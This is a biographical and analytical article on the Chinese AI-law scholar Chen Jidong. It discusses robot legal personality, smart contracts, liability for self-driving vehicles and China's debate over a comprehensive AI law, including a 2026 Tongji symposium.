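# Chen Jidong (陈吉栋): career and writings of a Chinese scholar of artificial intelligence law

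## Legal training and career in Shanghai

Chen Jidong (陈吉栋) is a Chinese legal scholar who writes about artificial intelligence and reportedly works at Tongji University Law School in Shanghai. Chen came to the subject from civil law, which governs relations between private parties. No public source found so far gives Chen's degrees, the universities that awarded them or the subject of any doctorate, so Chen's publications are the main evidence for the career.

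### Posts and dates

*论机器人的法律人格* ("The Legal Personality of Robots"), published on 15 May 2018 in the social-science edition of Shanghai University's journal, may be the earliest trace of Chen's career in Shanghai. The abstract gives Shanghai University Law School as the affiliation but doesn't name an author, so Chen's authorship remains unconfirmed. If Chen did write the article, Chen belonged to the law school in the spring of 2018, but the position is unknown, since a lecturer, a postdoctoral researcher or a doctoral student could have given that affiliation.

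The next fixed date is almost eight years later, when the Journal of Shanghai Institute of Socialism published Chen's *Enactment, Then Obsolescence?* (2026), a fourteen-page article on AI legislation, in its first issue of 2026. The Chinese listing, *制定即消亡?* (2026), gives the author's name in characters, which helps with identification because other people share the name. Neither the Chinese nor the English listing gives an affiliation.

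If both affiliations are right, Chen moved from Shanghai University to Tongji after May 2018. The date of the move and Chen's present title are missing. Chinese law journals usually print the author's post and degree in a note on the first page of an article, so Chen's printed articles are probably the best place to look for the date and title.

### The Shanghai centre for AI governance

Tongji does much of its work on AI law through the Shanghai Collaborative Innovation Center of AI Social Governance. Collaborative innovation centres are a Chinese category of research body meant to connect universities with outside partners. According to Fudan University's *AI Agent Safety and Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2026), an account of a Tongji symposium held that June, the centre's director is Jiang Huiling, the dean of Tongji Law School, and its secretary-general is Xu Gang, a vice dean.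 The school and the centre co-hosted the symposium, and Fudan credits the school with research on AI safety regulation that draws on the centre. The centre's founding date is missing.

No source found so far connects Chen with the centre, though some Tongji staff do belong to it. Tongji Law School's *王伟* (2026), a staff profile of the assistant professor Wang Wei, lists a research post at the centre alongside the one at the law school. The profile lists these as separate positions, so a post at the law school does not imply one at the centre. Chen is not among the speakers and moderators in Fudan's account of the symposium, but this is weak evidence because Chen may have missed it for unrelated reasons. No source found so far gives Chen a role in a learned society either.

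### What a civil lawyer studies

If a delivery robot runs into a cyclist, a criminal lawyer wants to know whether anyone committed an offence, and a regulator wants to know whether the robot should have been on the road. A civil lawyer asks who owes the cyclist money and on what legal basis. The civil lawyer would also deal with the contract under which a courier firm bought the robot, and with who owns it if the firm never finished paying.

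All of this rests on the division between legal subjects and legal objects. A legal subject has legal personality, which means it can hold rights and owe duties in its own name. A legal object is a thing over which subjects hold rights. The courier firm is a subject, so it can own the robot, sell it, sue over it and pay for the damage it does. The robot is an object and can do none of these things in law, however intelligent it is. Animals don't fit the division well. Under the German Civil Code, animals are not things, but the rules on things apply to them with some adjustments, and a dog's keeper is liable if it bites someone.

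Being a legal subject is also different from being able to act alone. Under China's Civil Code, in force since January 2021, a person can hold rights from birth. A baby can therefore own a flat but can't sell it, because children under eight have no capacity to perform legal acts and a guardian acts for them. From eight until eighteen, children normally have limited capacity: a twelve-year-old can buy a notebook, but a contract for a car needs a guardian's consent. Some proposals for AI start from this existing legal status, in which a being holds rights but needs someone else to exercise many of them.

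### How a company becomes a person

Companies, like human beings, are legal subjects. To form one in China, the founders adopt articles of association, commit capital, choose a name and an address, and set up decision-making bodies. They then apply to the registration authority, and the company becomes a legal person on the day the authority issues its business licence.

From then on, the company owns its own property and owes its own debts. If it can't pay, its creditors can take its assets, but the shareholders ordinarily lose no more than the capital they committed. A human legal representative signs on the company's behalf, and the signature binds the company, not the signer. But a court can make shareholders liable for the company's debts if they have abused its separate status to escape creditors and seriously harmed them.

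A company is a legal person despite having no body or mind, so a machine's lack of a mind can't by itself rule out legal personality. *论机器人的法律人格* similarly observes that the class of civil-law subjects has tended to grow, and that legal technique doesn't prevent robots from being added. But a company has people inside it who decide what it does, and assets that a creditor can seize. A robot declared a legal person would have neither unless the law also supplied them. The comparison with companies therefore shows that the law could make a machine a legal subject, but it tells us much less about whether anyone would benefit.

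### What a legal fiction does

One way to extend personality is through a legal fiction (拟制), a rule that treats something as what it is not for a limited legal purpose. Under the Civil Code, for example, a person's capacity to hold rights begins at birth. By that rule alone, a child whose father died a month before the delivery would inherit nothing. The Code therefore treats the fetus as already having that capacity where an inheritance or a gift is at stake. If the child is stillborn, the capacity counts as never having existed.

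The legislature knows that the fetus has not been born but attaches the consequence anyway, because the alternative is unfair. A fiction therefore differs from a presumption, which is a guess about the facts that contrary evidence can defeat. A fiction is also narrow, so the rule on inheritance doesn't make the fetus a person for every other purpose.

German jurists have long disagreed about whether a company is a fiction. Friedrich Carl von Savigny is usually associated with the view that it is, and Otto von Gierke with the reply that a corporation is a real social body which the law merely recognises. The disagreement matters for AI because the first view lets a legislature confer personality wherever that is useful, while the second requires that there be something to recognise.

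*确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* ("Rethinking on Establishing the Legal Subject Status of Artificial Intelligence") proposes such a fiction for AI agents in its abstract. The law would treat them as persons of limited capacity, like the twelve-year-old above, and borrow the rules on guardians to govern their dealings with others. An agent might make small purchases in its own name but would need its guardian's approval for large ones. The guardian would be responsible for any harm the agent caused.

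The construction is neat, but its last step weakens it. Under the Civil Code, a child who has property pays compensation out of it first, and the guardian makes up the rest. An AI agent has no property, so unless the law gave it some, the guardian would pay every time, and the cyclist would end up in roughly the same position as under a rule holding the owner liable. The legislature would also have to decide whether the guardian is the developer, the owner, or the person using the agent at the time, which is the old dispute about who should pay. The fiction is more useful for contracts, where it would at least provide a rule for which of the agent's agreements are valid. According to the abstract, it would also resolve at the root the disruption that new kinds of rights-holder bring to several areas of law, which seems too much to expect from a borrowed status.

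### Why machines that act on their own are a problem for civil law

A vending machine causes no difficulty because its owner decides in advance what it will sell and at what price. The contract is between the owner and the customer. If the machine gives the wrong change, one can trace the error to a part or an instruction, and from there to a person.

That tracing becomes harder once a machine works out its own steps. Suppose a firm instructs a program to keep a warehouse stocked, and the program chooses suppliers, negotiates prices and places orders. Contract law requires an intention to be bound, but no human being intended or even knew of any particular order. The firm's general intention to accept whatever the program ordered can fill that gap in ordinary cases, but it works less well if the program buys forty tonnes of the wrong product from a supplier who had every reason to think the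 order was genuine.

Compensation for harm raises a similar difficulty. People must ordinarily pay for damage they cause through fault, which usually means failing to guard against something they could have foreseen. If a system learned its behaviour from data, its maker may not have been able to foresee what it did, and its user may have understood even less. Product liability, the duty of makers and sellers to compensate for harm from defective products, helps because the injured person need not prove the maker's fault. But Chinese law excuses a maker who proves that the defect did not exist when the product entered circulation, and if a machine keeps learning after it is sold, lawyers can dispute when the defect began.

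A machine's independence also depends on what people let it do. The same model may suggest an order for a manager to approve, or place the order itself. The manager's approval is a human decision to which the law can attach responsibility, but a firm that lets the model order directly has removed that decision, perhaps to save a salary. This weakens the case for treating the machine as a legal subject, since the firm chose the arrangement, profits from it, and could reasonably carry the risk. Civil law has long made people answer for things they don't fully control, such as their dogs. So the gap is real but probably narrower than talk of autonomous machines suggests, and stricter rules for owners and makers might close a good part of it without creating a new kind of legal person.

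### The turn to artificial intelligence

Chen's reasons for taking up these questions are not documented. If the robot article is Chen's, Chen had begun writing about them by May 2018.

Liu Yanhong (刘艳红, 2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, a polemic against the fashion for AI in Chinese legal scholarship, describes rapid growth in criminal-law writing on the subject from 2017 onwards. Liu suggests that this may be partly due to the policy signal in the government's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, published that year. Chen's civil-law article on robots, from the spring of 2018, fits the pattern, but the timing doesn't show that the plan or the fashion influenced Chen, because articles take months to write and review, and Chen's interest in the subject may be much older than the article.

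In Liu's view, many of the new works joined "AI" to "law" more or less at random, invented false problems, and abandoned the doctrinal method, which answers legal questions by interpreting and ordering the law in force. The robot article's subtitle, 基于法释义学的讨论, describes it as a discussion based on that method. The article appeared the year before Liu's criticism, so it can't have been a reply, but its author had already favored a doctrinal approach to writing about robots. That would have been a natural choice for someone trained in civil law.

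## From robot personality to smart contracts and intelligent vehicles

If Chen wrote *论机器人的法律人格*, the 2018 article on the legal personality of robots, its abstract is the fullest statement of Chen's private-law views found so far. No citation found so far confirms Chen's authorship, but a prize list from a conference for graduate law students makes it a little more plausible. 苏州大学王健法学院's *2017 年长三角法学研究生论文发布会获奖名单* (2017) lists a 陈吉栋 from Shanghai Jiao Tong University as a first-prize winner for a critique of how Chinese scholars classify unjust enrichment. This part of civil law lets people recover benefits that someone else holds without a legal ground, such as a payment sent to the wrong account. If this is the same person, Chen was working on technical private law in Shanghai a year before the robot article appeared there. But the list doesn't connect the prizewinner with Shanghai University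 or Tongji.

### An object in principle, a subject by exception

The article begins with current law, which does not recognize robots as legal subjects, though there is no technical obstacle to doing so. It then covers the debate abroad over whether the law should recognize them, which it divides into two camps.

One camp treats robots as objects. Some of its members rely on product liability, while others would apply the rules on animals by analogy. The article rejects both approaches because robots are developing too fast and becoming too intelligent for them. The other camp treats robots as subjects, either as agents of a human principal or as holders of an electronic personality. The article rejects these approaches too, because AI was still "weak", which usually means limited to particular tasks. It proposes treating AI as an object in principle and, by legal fiction, as a subject in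 specified situations.

There is some tension between rejecting the object theories because of what robots will become and rejecting the subject theories because of what robots were in 2018. A defender of product liability could answer that a rule that suits present machines is good enough until the machines change. The fiction is meant to cover both periods, and the abstract describes it as a foundation for dealing with future AI.

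Sun Zhanli (孙占利, 2018), in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析*, also treats robot personality as a legal fiction, but one that comes much later. Sun expects a "tool" theory, a "control" theory and a fiction theory to apply in turn, and fictional personality may come only with strong AI. Before that, robots might hold a few particular rights, such as copyright, with the benefits in effect going to the public domain. Sun also requires a robot to have its own consciousness and be able to express intent before it can have personality. Chen's 2018 article seems to require neither, so the law could grant personality earlier but would lose an obvious test for when to do so.

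### A care robot pays too much

Suppose an elderly woman lives with a care robot and has told it to keep the cupboard full. When household supplies run low, the robot orders good ones from an online shop for 900 yuan. She would have bought ordinary ones for 400.

If the robot is only a product, the order is hers, just as if she had sent it from her phone. The contract binds her, and she owes the shop 900 yuan. Product liability hardly helps her recover the extra 500 yuan from the manufacturer, because she received sound goods, though at a high price, and nothing injured her or damaged her property. She might have a better claim under her contract for the robot, if the seller promised that it would compare prices. Chinese consumer law also lets online buyers return most goods within seven days without giving a reason, so she could probably send the supplies back.

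Under the rules on animals, if the robot knocks over a visitor, its keeper pays. The rules are much less useful when the robot orders goods. A dog that takes a sausage from a butcher's counter hasn't bought it, so the keeper owes the butcher compensation but not the price. If the analogy were followed strictly, a robot's order would never give the shop a contract, and the woman would have to return the goods as an unjust enrichment, so few shops would sell to robots.

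Treating the robot as her agent gives a more sensible answer. Under the Civil Code, a purchase binds the principal if the agent had authority to make it. Her instruction to keep the cupboard full probably covers this one, so she would owe the 900 yuan. An agent who does the job badly may owe the principal compensation, but the robot has no money. If she had set a limit of 500 yuan, the order would exceed the robot's authority and wouldn't bind her unless she approved it afterwards or the shop had good reason to believe the robot had authority. If neither applied, the shop could ordinarily claim against the agent, but again the robot has no money.

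Supporters of making robots legal subjects can argue that this is still an improvement for users, because people who aren't automatically bound by a machine's odd purchases will trust it more and spend less time checking it. They are right about users, but the shop now bears the loss and will either do the checking itself or raise its prices.

With an electronic personality, the robot could be the buyer. It would owe the 900 yuan from its own account, and the shop couldn't pursue the woman. But she would most likely have to fund that account, so she would still lose the same 500 yuan indirectly. If the robot ordered goods for 90,000 yuan with only 2,000 in its account, the shop, rather than the woman, would bear the rest.

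The 2018 article's abstract doesn't name the situations its solution covers, so its application here is a guess. If routine shopping were one of them, the law would presumably treat the robot as her agent for the purchase, and as her property and the manufacturer's product for everything else. She would owe the shop 900 yuan if her instruction covered the order, and nothing if the order broke a limit that the shop could see. The agency theory gives the same result, but this solution doesn't require robots in general to be persons. The result is reasonable, although a statute could reach it more directly by making a machine's orders bind its owner up to any limit the owner has disclosed.

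### Which situations, and whose money

The missing list of situations matters because the law's effect would depend on it. The legislature could list transactions, such as purchases below a certain sum, or machines, such as those on a public register. A list of small purchases would cover a cheap voice assistant that orders milk. A list of registered machines might exclude that assistant but allow a registered robot to sell its owner's flat.

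The abstract doesn't mention assets either. In *人工智能民事主体资格论*, Shi Guanbin (石冠彬, 2019) suggests compulsory insurance, which would serve the same purpose for a robot as registered capital does for a company. In an article on copyright, *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护*, Shi adds the robot's earnings from creative and other work. The owner would enjoy these on the robot's behalf until the robot caused harm. The victim could then draw on them after the insurance money. This would not help the shop in the example much, since a care robot may earn nothing and the scheme is designed to cover harm, not unpaid bills. Shi sees no legal obstacle to robot personality, but also no urgency while existing law is adequate.

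Roman law had a similar arrangement. A slave was property but often managed a fund, the *peculium*, and outsiders who made contracts with the slave could sue the master up to the value of that fund. If the master had ordered the transaction, the master was liable for all of it. The law can therefore let something it treats as property make contracts, and attach money to those contracts, without making it a legal person, which counts against the need for a fiction of personhood.

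### Are robots more like animals than companies?

In *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思*, Feng Jie (冯洁, 2019) argues in detail against robot personality. Feng sets two conditions for being a legal subject. The first is having a will, which Feng defines as being aware of rights and duties and able to choose or correct one's conduct accordingly. The second is that the law has good reason to grant the status. Companies meet the first condition indirectly, because the law treats the acts of the people who run them as the companies' own. They meet the second because separate assets and limited liability serve human interests.

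Feng thinks chimpanzees fail the first condition, even though they recognise themselves in mirrors and grieve for their dead. If a keeper hits a chimpanzee for taking another's banana, it learns that taking bananas has bad results, but not that it is wrong. Feng thinks the same is true of a learning machine, since its algorithm only connects one act with permission and another with a penalty. A robot also doesn't consist of people, as a company does, so the law has no human will to attribute to it.

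Babies also fail this test, yet they are legal subjects. Some people never develop the capacity and still keep their legal personality, so it isn't enough to reply that babies grow into it. If a guardian's will is enough for them, a statute could in principle give a robot a guardian too. Feng says that no human represents a robot in this way, because a strong AI acts on its own "will". That describes how robots work now but doesn't show that the law couldn't create such a relationship.

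Feng also holds that an entity either has personality or doesn't, however many or few rights it has. This seems to rule out treating something as a subject only in specified situations. The fetus is an awkward case for this view because it counts as a subject only for purposes such as inheritance and gifts. The disagreement is also partly about terminology. Feng calls AI "strong" once it learns its own rules from data, and thought such systems were already emerging in 2019, whereas the 2018 article described the AI of its time as weak.

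Feng's second condition is harder to satisfy. Someone has to pay for the harm a robot does, and Feng considers three arrangements. If the owner, maker or user pays, the robot is a tool and personality adds nothing. If they set up a compensation fund, the fund can be the legal person. If they buy compulsory insurance, the cost spreads across society, as it does with cars. Feng also imagines a pet owner who sets aside a small sum as the pet's "own" property and tells a bitten passer-by that no more is available. Giving a robot its own assets would let its owner limit compensation in the same way. Feng allows one exception, for a robot that can itself profit from its operation, but Shi's robot wouldn't clearly qualify because its owner enjoys the earnings.

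On Feng's own account, human beings pay in the end for companies as well as for robots, so this can't settle the matter. The better argument is that limited liability for companies encourages people to invest, while a comparable benefit from limiting liability for care robots is hard to see. In *对机器人"法律人格论"的质疑*, Xie Zhengshan (解正山, 2020) also questions robot personality and studies civil liability for harm that robots cause. The critics seem to have the stronger case on harm, but Feng's argument has less force for the care robot's shopping, where the difficulty is whether a contract exists and with whom.

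### False problems and the doctrinal method

Liu Yanhong would rather not have the debate at all. Liu's chief example of a false problem is Sophia, the talking robot to which Saudi Arabia gave citizenship in October 2017. Liu regards the citizenship as a publicity stunt from which legal scholars have nothing to learn. Liu also asks which of the countless kinds of machine would have the capacity to hold rights, whether developers would need a robot's consent before changing its program, and whether anyone could still own it. Liu agrees with Feng that the money from compulsory insurance and funds is still human money.

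No reply by Chen was found, but one can be inferred from the 2018 abstract. The article agrees with Liu that current law doesn't make robots subjects and that discussion should begin by interpreting that law. Its argument, as summarized in the abstract, doesn't depend on Sophia. If a robot remains an object except in specified situations, its owner can still sell it and its developer can still reprogram it, so two of Liu's questions largely disappear. Liu also accepts that applying old doctrine to new settings is a legitimate task, and the care robot's order seems to be an example.

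It is harder to say which machines would qualify. A court can apply the fiction about the fetus because the legislature wrote it into the Code, but the Code has no such provision for robots. Either the legislature has to add one, which means the article is proposing new law after all, or courts have to extend an existing rule by analogy, as the animal theory already does. Liu objects to scholars who answer each new problem with a new statute and pay little attention to the legal system as a whole. A fiction without a defined scope is open to that objection, even if it starts from the doctrinal method.

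### Smart contracts and organisations run by code

No public source found so far confirms that Chen has published on smart contracts, organisations run by code, personal information or intelligent vehicles, so Chen's views on these subjects remain unknown. However, some of the questions they raise follow closely from those about the care robot, and other scholars have worked on them.

Suppose the woman's family replaces the robot's open-ended shopping with a smart contract, a blockchain program that pays the shop 400 yuan each month once the courier's system records a delivery. Liu Shengjun (刘胜军, 2026), in *智能合约的交易成本挑战与合同法因应*, classifies smart contracts as conditional contracts in the form of a program. In a conditional contract, an ordinary civil-law device, the parties make a legal effect depend on an uncertain future event. The family and the shop agreed on the terms in advance, so nobody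 has to ask whether the machine had a will of its own.

Liu Shengjun argues that automating performance makes that stage of a transaction much cheaper but shifts costs to the stages before and after it. Beforehand, the parties have to turn their agreement into exact code, look for bugs and perhaps deal with someone whose identity they don't know. Afterwards, the rules for settling disputes on the blockchain are unclear, and going to court costs more than it would over a contract in ordinary language.

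The program is also rigid. If the woman spends March in hospital, a shop assistant might agree to skip a delivery, but the program will pay as usual if the parcel arrives. A data feed from outside the blockchain could report the hospital stay, but only if somebody had included it in advance. Liu Shengjun therefore considers smart contracts unsuitable for continuing relationships and favours combining code with a contract in ordinary language, which would probably let the family arrange exceptions with the shop.

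*论智能合约的私法构造* (Wu Ye 吴烨, 2020) focuses more on the right to cancel. A party may be legally entitled to cancel, for instance after a fraud, but the program has already carried out the contract, and its performance is very hard to reverse. Wu argues that existing contract law can still be used to interpret these transactions, and wants remedies built around protecting reliance. Even if a court cannot undo a blockchain entry, it can order the shop to pay the money back.

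More unusually, Wu classifies smart contracts as "status contracts" (身份合同) because the system's consensus mechanism identifies the parties. Wu would borrow ideas from the law of associations to govern them. This approach seems too elaborate for a monthly delivery of household supplies. It fits better where many people put money into a common pool and use code to count their votes and make the payments. A civil lawyer then has to decide whether the pool is an organisation or only a set of contracts between its members.

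A pool of this kind may never have registered as a company or a partnership. The answer matters a lot to its members because, if a court finds a partnership contract instead, they are jointly and severally liable for the pool's debts, and someone who put in 1,000 yuan could owe far more. The comparison with companies is weak for robots but works fairly well here, because the pool, unlike a care robot, has people who make decisions and assets that a creditor might reach.

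### Intelligent vehicles

Intelligent vehicles raise the question of assets again because they can do far more expensive damage than a care robot. Feng Jue (馮珏), in *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎*, a Japanese-language article on the assets behind liability for self-driving accidents, discusses a proposal by Xu Zhongyuan (許中縁). The law would give the car an "instrumental personality", and a fund set up by manufacturers, developers and drivers would count as its assets. Feng Jue opposes this. In Feng Jue's view, supporters of this legal fiction have to prove that it is necessary and a reasonable means to its end, but they had only compared robots with companies.

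Suppose such a car injures a pedestrian whose losses come to 1.5 million yuan, and its fund holds 1 million. If the car is the only debtor, the pedestrian is left 500,000 yuan short. If the manufacturer or owner must make up the difference, the pedestrian is fully compensated, but the car's legal personality has added nothing that an ordinary fund couldn't provide. China's compulsory motor insurance already provides a fixed amount of cover for each car and pays an injured third party before the person liable does, without making the car a legal subject.

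It is less obvious who that person should be when software is driving. Shenzhen's regulations on intelligent connected vehicles, in force since August 2022, cover accidents for which the vehicle's side is responsible. The driver pays, or the owner or manager if a fully autonomous car had no driver. Whoever pays can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the accident. The pedestrian can therefore claim without first proving what went wrong in the software, and the law still treats the car as an object. For road accidents, at least, this is some evidence against the 2018 article's claim that theories treating robots as objects can't keep up with the technology.

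## The case for and against a Chinese AI law

By 2026 Chen was writing about AI legislation as a whole, a much broader subject than the legal status of robots. China has no comprehensive AI law, meaning a single national statute on AI rather than separate rules for particular uses. The title of Chen's *Enactment, Then Obsolescence?* raises the question of whether AI legislation goes out of date once it takes effect. The subtitle describes such legislation as a "thrilling leap" (惊险的跳跃), a phrase that appears to be borrowed from the Chinese translation of Marx's *Capital*, where it refers to the moment when a seller has to turn goods into money. Marx remarks that a failed leap hurts the owner of the goods rather than the goods themselves.

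The journal's Chinese listing places the article in a column on the intelligent revolution and global governance. The listing has no abstract and the title ends in a question mark, so Chen's position on a comprehensive law is unknown. No source found so far confirms that Chen wrote an earlier article on the structure of AI law, or that he helped draft a bill or advised on one.

The European Union's AI Act illustrates the worry about obsolescence. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 dealt mainly with AI systems built for particular uses and had no special rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and legislators added rules for such models before adopting the Act in 2024. If they had finished two years earlier, part of the Act would have been out of date within months. But some provisions become outdated faster than others. A duty to tell people that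 they are talking to a machine can stay relevant through several generations of software, while a threshold based on computing power may not. The Act has such a threshold and lets the Commission change the number without a new statute.

### Drafts and plans since 2023

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, announced in May 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, as DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* recounts. Its plan for the year included sending a draft to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese statutes. But the five-year plan that the Standing Committee published that September didn't mention an AI law.

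Scholars had already begun writing their own drafts, which have no legal force but give officials a text to borrow from or argue with. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is a translation of one that a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released in August 2023. Its best-known feature is a "negative list" of kinds of AI that would require a permit to develop or provide.

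A second group proposed a draft on 16 March 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The draft gives special attention to "critical AI" and sets penalties for violations. Its drafters include Zhang Linghan (张凌寒) of China University of Political Science and Law and Yang Jianjun (杨建军) of Northwest University of Political Science and Law (*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*). It sets out when developers, providers or users are liable for the misuse of AI tools. It would also allow training on copyrighted material in most cases and protect content that people create with AI's help. The liability rules, the most interesting part for a civil lawyer, assign responsibility to people and firms, whereas the 2018 robot article would sometimes treat the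 machine itself as a subject.

In December 2025 Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and vice president of Zhang's university, called for progress on an AI law in an article in Legal Daily, the Communist Party's legal newspaper. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) reported that this revived the debate. The official project moved again on 11 May 2026, when the State Council and the Standing Committee both published their plans for the year. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes both plans. The State Council wanted to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee asked the bodies concerned to proceed with research and drafting but left the timing of any deliberation to circumstances, so the law remained in preparation with no promise of a vote.

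Officials have sounded more eager since then. At the end of July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it would speed up work on the "AI Law", as IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported. The Beijing News's *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法* (2026) reported a similar message from a Justice Ministry official on 2 November. The next day Wang Ruomeng of the planning agency promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, alongside separate laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported Wang's remarks, noted that China still had no single national statute on AI as of 4 November. It also listed another academic draft that Zhejiang University had produced in October.

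Wang's remarks suggest that a comprehensive law would sit above the specialised rules without replacing them. Even if a bill reaches the Standing Committee soon, it would probably take months to pass, because the committee usually considers a bill at three sessions, about two months apart. Chen's article came out before the May plans, so it can't have been a response to them.

### What only a statute can do

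China already has many laws that apply to AI. In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi Zhenfeng (支振锋) of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences lists the Civil Code, the Criminal Law, and the statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Ministries and regulators have added rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, describe the result as an interplay of fragmented laws, technical standards and rules for particular sectors. In their case studies of self-driving cars and financial AI, regulators began with local pilot projects and moved towards national standards.

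The strongest legal argument for a statute comes from China's Legislation Law, which reserves the basic institutions of civil law for the national legislature. A ministry can require the maker of a care robot to register its algorithm, but it can't make the robot a legal subject, even for small purchases, and it probably couldn't create a new ground for an injured visitor to sue. Where no statute or State Council regulation covers a matter, ministry rules may set only warnings, public criticism and limited fines, and a limited fine may not deter a large technology company. Legal Daily quotes Zhi, who is in no hurry for a comprehensive law, as wanting to move the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to a higher legal level to strengthen their authority and enforcement.

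But this is an argument for legislation, not necessarily for a comprehensive AI law. The legislature could amend the Civil Code's rules on product liability. It has already added provisions on AI to the Cybersecurity Law.

A comprehensive law needs a further justification, and Wang Yi (王怡) offers one in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026), arguing that China's scattered rules leave gaps in some places and overlap in others because no central purpose unites them. In a hypothetical case, a hospital that uses a waiting-room chatbot to ask patients about their symptoms might be subject to the rules on generative AI, medical devices and personal information. It could face three sets of paperwork and still have no rule on when a nurse has to step in.

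Wang Yi would make trust the central purpose of the law. Wang Yi argues that legislators keep trading efficiency, safety and innovation against one another, so that each gain looks like a loss elsewhere, and that a law that made algorithms, data, the parties involved and governance trustworthy would bring the three into harmony. This seems too optimistic. If another year of testing made the chatbot safer, patients would have more reason to trust it, but they would also spend that year without it. Someone would still have to decide whether the delay was worthwhile, even if the law's aim was trust. The complaint about gaps and overlaps is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on the theory of trust.

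### A short law or a detailed one

Supporters of a comprehensive law disagree about how much it should contain. Zhang Linghan, in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), wants a statute of general provisions (总则式) that aims at development, puts human beings at the centre and leaves room to improve the system gradually. One reason is that the law has to cope with uncertainty about how AI will develop.

China used the same technique for its Civil Code. The National People's Congress passed the General Provisions of the Civil Law, with common rules on persons, transactions and agency, in 2017, and the full Code in 2020. But China already had detailed statutes on contracts, property and compensation for harm, so the General Provisions were never the only civil law in force. A general AI law would depend mostly on ministry rules, which are less detailed than those statutes and change more often. The AI law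 would probably go out of date slowly, but partly because it would settle so few questions.

In the Legal Daily interview, Dai Xin (戴昕), a vice dean of Peking University Law School, also favours a framework, with two layers. The first sets out which social values and interests the industry must take seriously, and the second settles who decides each question and by what procedure. For instance, instead of listing every high-risk use of AI, the statute could specify which regulator keeps the list and whom that regulator must consult before changing it. That seems a better way to keep the law from going out of date than vague principles, because the law would include a procedure for updating it.

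Scholars also disagree about what the law should aim for. A contribution to a forum in Beihang University's journal, *人工智能法的核心立法目标* (2024), gives safety and development equal weight and proposes writing a principle of accountable safety into the law. For Zhang, the aim is development. The two positions may differ less than they seem, since the draft Zhang helped write includes supervision and penalties. The difference would show when a regulator had to interpret an unclear provision, such as one on whether a firm may release a model before it has finished testing.

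Lin Huanmin (林洹民), in *论人工智能立法的基本路径* (2024), would base the law on rights and duties, including new kinds of rights, rather than on risk management. Regulators would adjust the details through experiments such as sandboxes, which let firms try a product under supervision. This approach is the closest to civil law. A right to have a human review a machine's decision could mean a second opinion from a doctor in a hospital and a call from a loan officer at a bank, and legislators wouldn't have to foresee either case. But firms may not learn what the right requires until a court tells them. Rights also help only people who know that something has gone wrong, and a job applicant rejected by a program may never find out there was anything to challenge.

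In *我国人工智能立法的模式选择与制度展开* (2024), Hu Ming and Hong Tao (胡铭、洪涛) propose a basic law supplemented by two others, one to promote the industry and one on technical standards. The standards could then change without changes to the basic law. They also wrote that research should move on from whether to legislate to how. The State Council's 2023 plan made that reasonable, but two years later whether to legislate was still an open question.

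### Reasons to wait

Zhi Zhenfeng thinks China should make rules for particular fields first and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe. Zhi points out that short, quick rules have dealt with actual problems such as the misuse of face recognition. AI's uses also differ so much that a law covering all of them could end up as empty principles. Meanwhile, court cases and local legislation can provide experience for a later national law. The civil-law scholar Mei Xiaying (梅夏英) also held in 2025 that the time for a unified law had not fully come.

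Zhi's three conditions for knowing when to act are that legislators understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how the present rules work in practice. The last two are sensible, and officials could check them by collecting cases and asking firms. The first is a problem because AI keeps changing. A cautious legislator could say in 2036, just as in 2026, that nobody yet understands where the technology is heading. Without a more definite test, such as a run of cases in which two ministries' rules conflict, this condition could postpone the law indefinitely.

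Local trials are a better reason for patience, at least for some kinds of AI. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state news magazine 瞭望, presents local AI legislation as exploratory work for later safety rules. Shanghai and Shenzhen both passed regulations to promote the AI industry in 2022. A city can learn a lot from letting self-driving cars onto its streets, because the cars and most of the accidents stay in the city. But a chatbot from Shanghai may have users in every province on the day of its release, so Shanghai can't see a rule's full effect by testing it on its own residents. Cities also can't change the basic institutions of civil law, so local trials won't show whether a robot should be able to own anything.

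### The June 2026 symposium at Tongji

Tongji held its fifth symposium on AI and law on 6 June 2026, less than a month after the two legislative plans came out. The theme was the safety of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) and what legislation should do about them, according to Fudan University's account, which doesn't mention Chen.

Zhou Hanhua (周汉华), a distinguished professor at Tongji Law School, gave the most sceptical keynote, titled "Painting Ghosts Is Easiest". The title alludes to a story in the ancient book *Han Feizi*, in which a painter tells a king that dogs and horses are hard to paint because people see them every day, while ghosts are easy because nobody knows what they look like. Zhou's point seems to be that it is easy to draft rules against disasters that nobody has seen.

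Zhou warned against copying foreign law and against the illusion that legislation can guard against extreme risks. Zhou also questioned the assumption that strong regulation in advance prevents harm. Wang Yi gives some support to the warning about foreign law, noting that critics blame Europe's strict risk tiers for burdening small firms, and America's looser approach for data misuse and discrimination.

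Zhou's argument is weaker on extreme risks, if it is that the law should leave them alone. Fire regulations are worth having even though they don't prevent every fire. The usual alternative to regulating in advance is to make firms pay for harm afterwards, which works badly when the harm is very large. A company with assets of 10 million yuan can't lose more than that, so an accident costing 10 billion is no worse for it than one costing 10 million, and it has too little reason to spend money on preventing the bigger one. Compulsory insurance would help, though insurers may not want to cover a loss they can't estimate. Jiang Huiling, the dean of Zhou's law school, had opened the same symposium by calling for legal governance to shift towards prevention.

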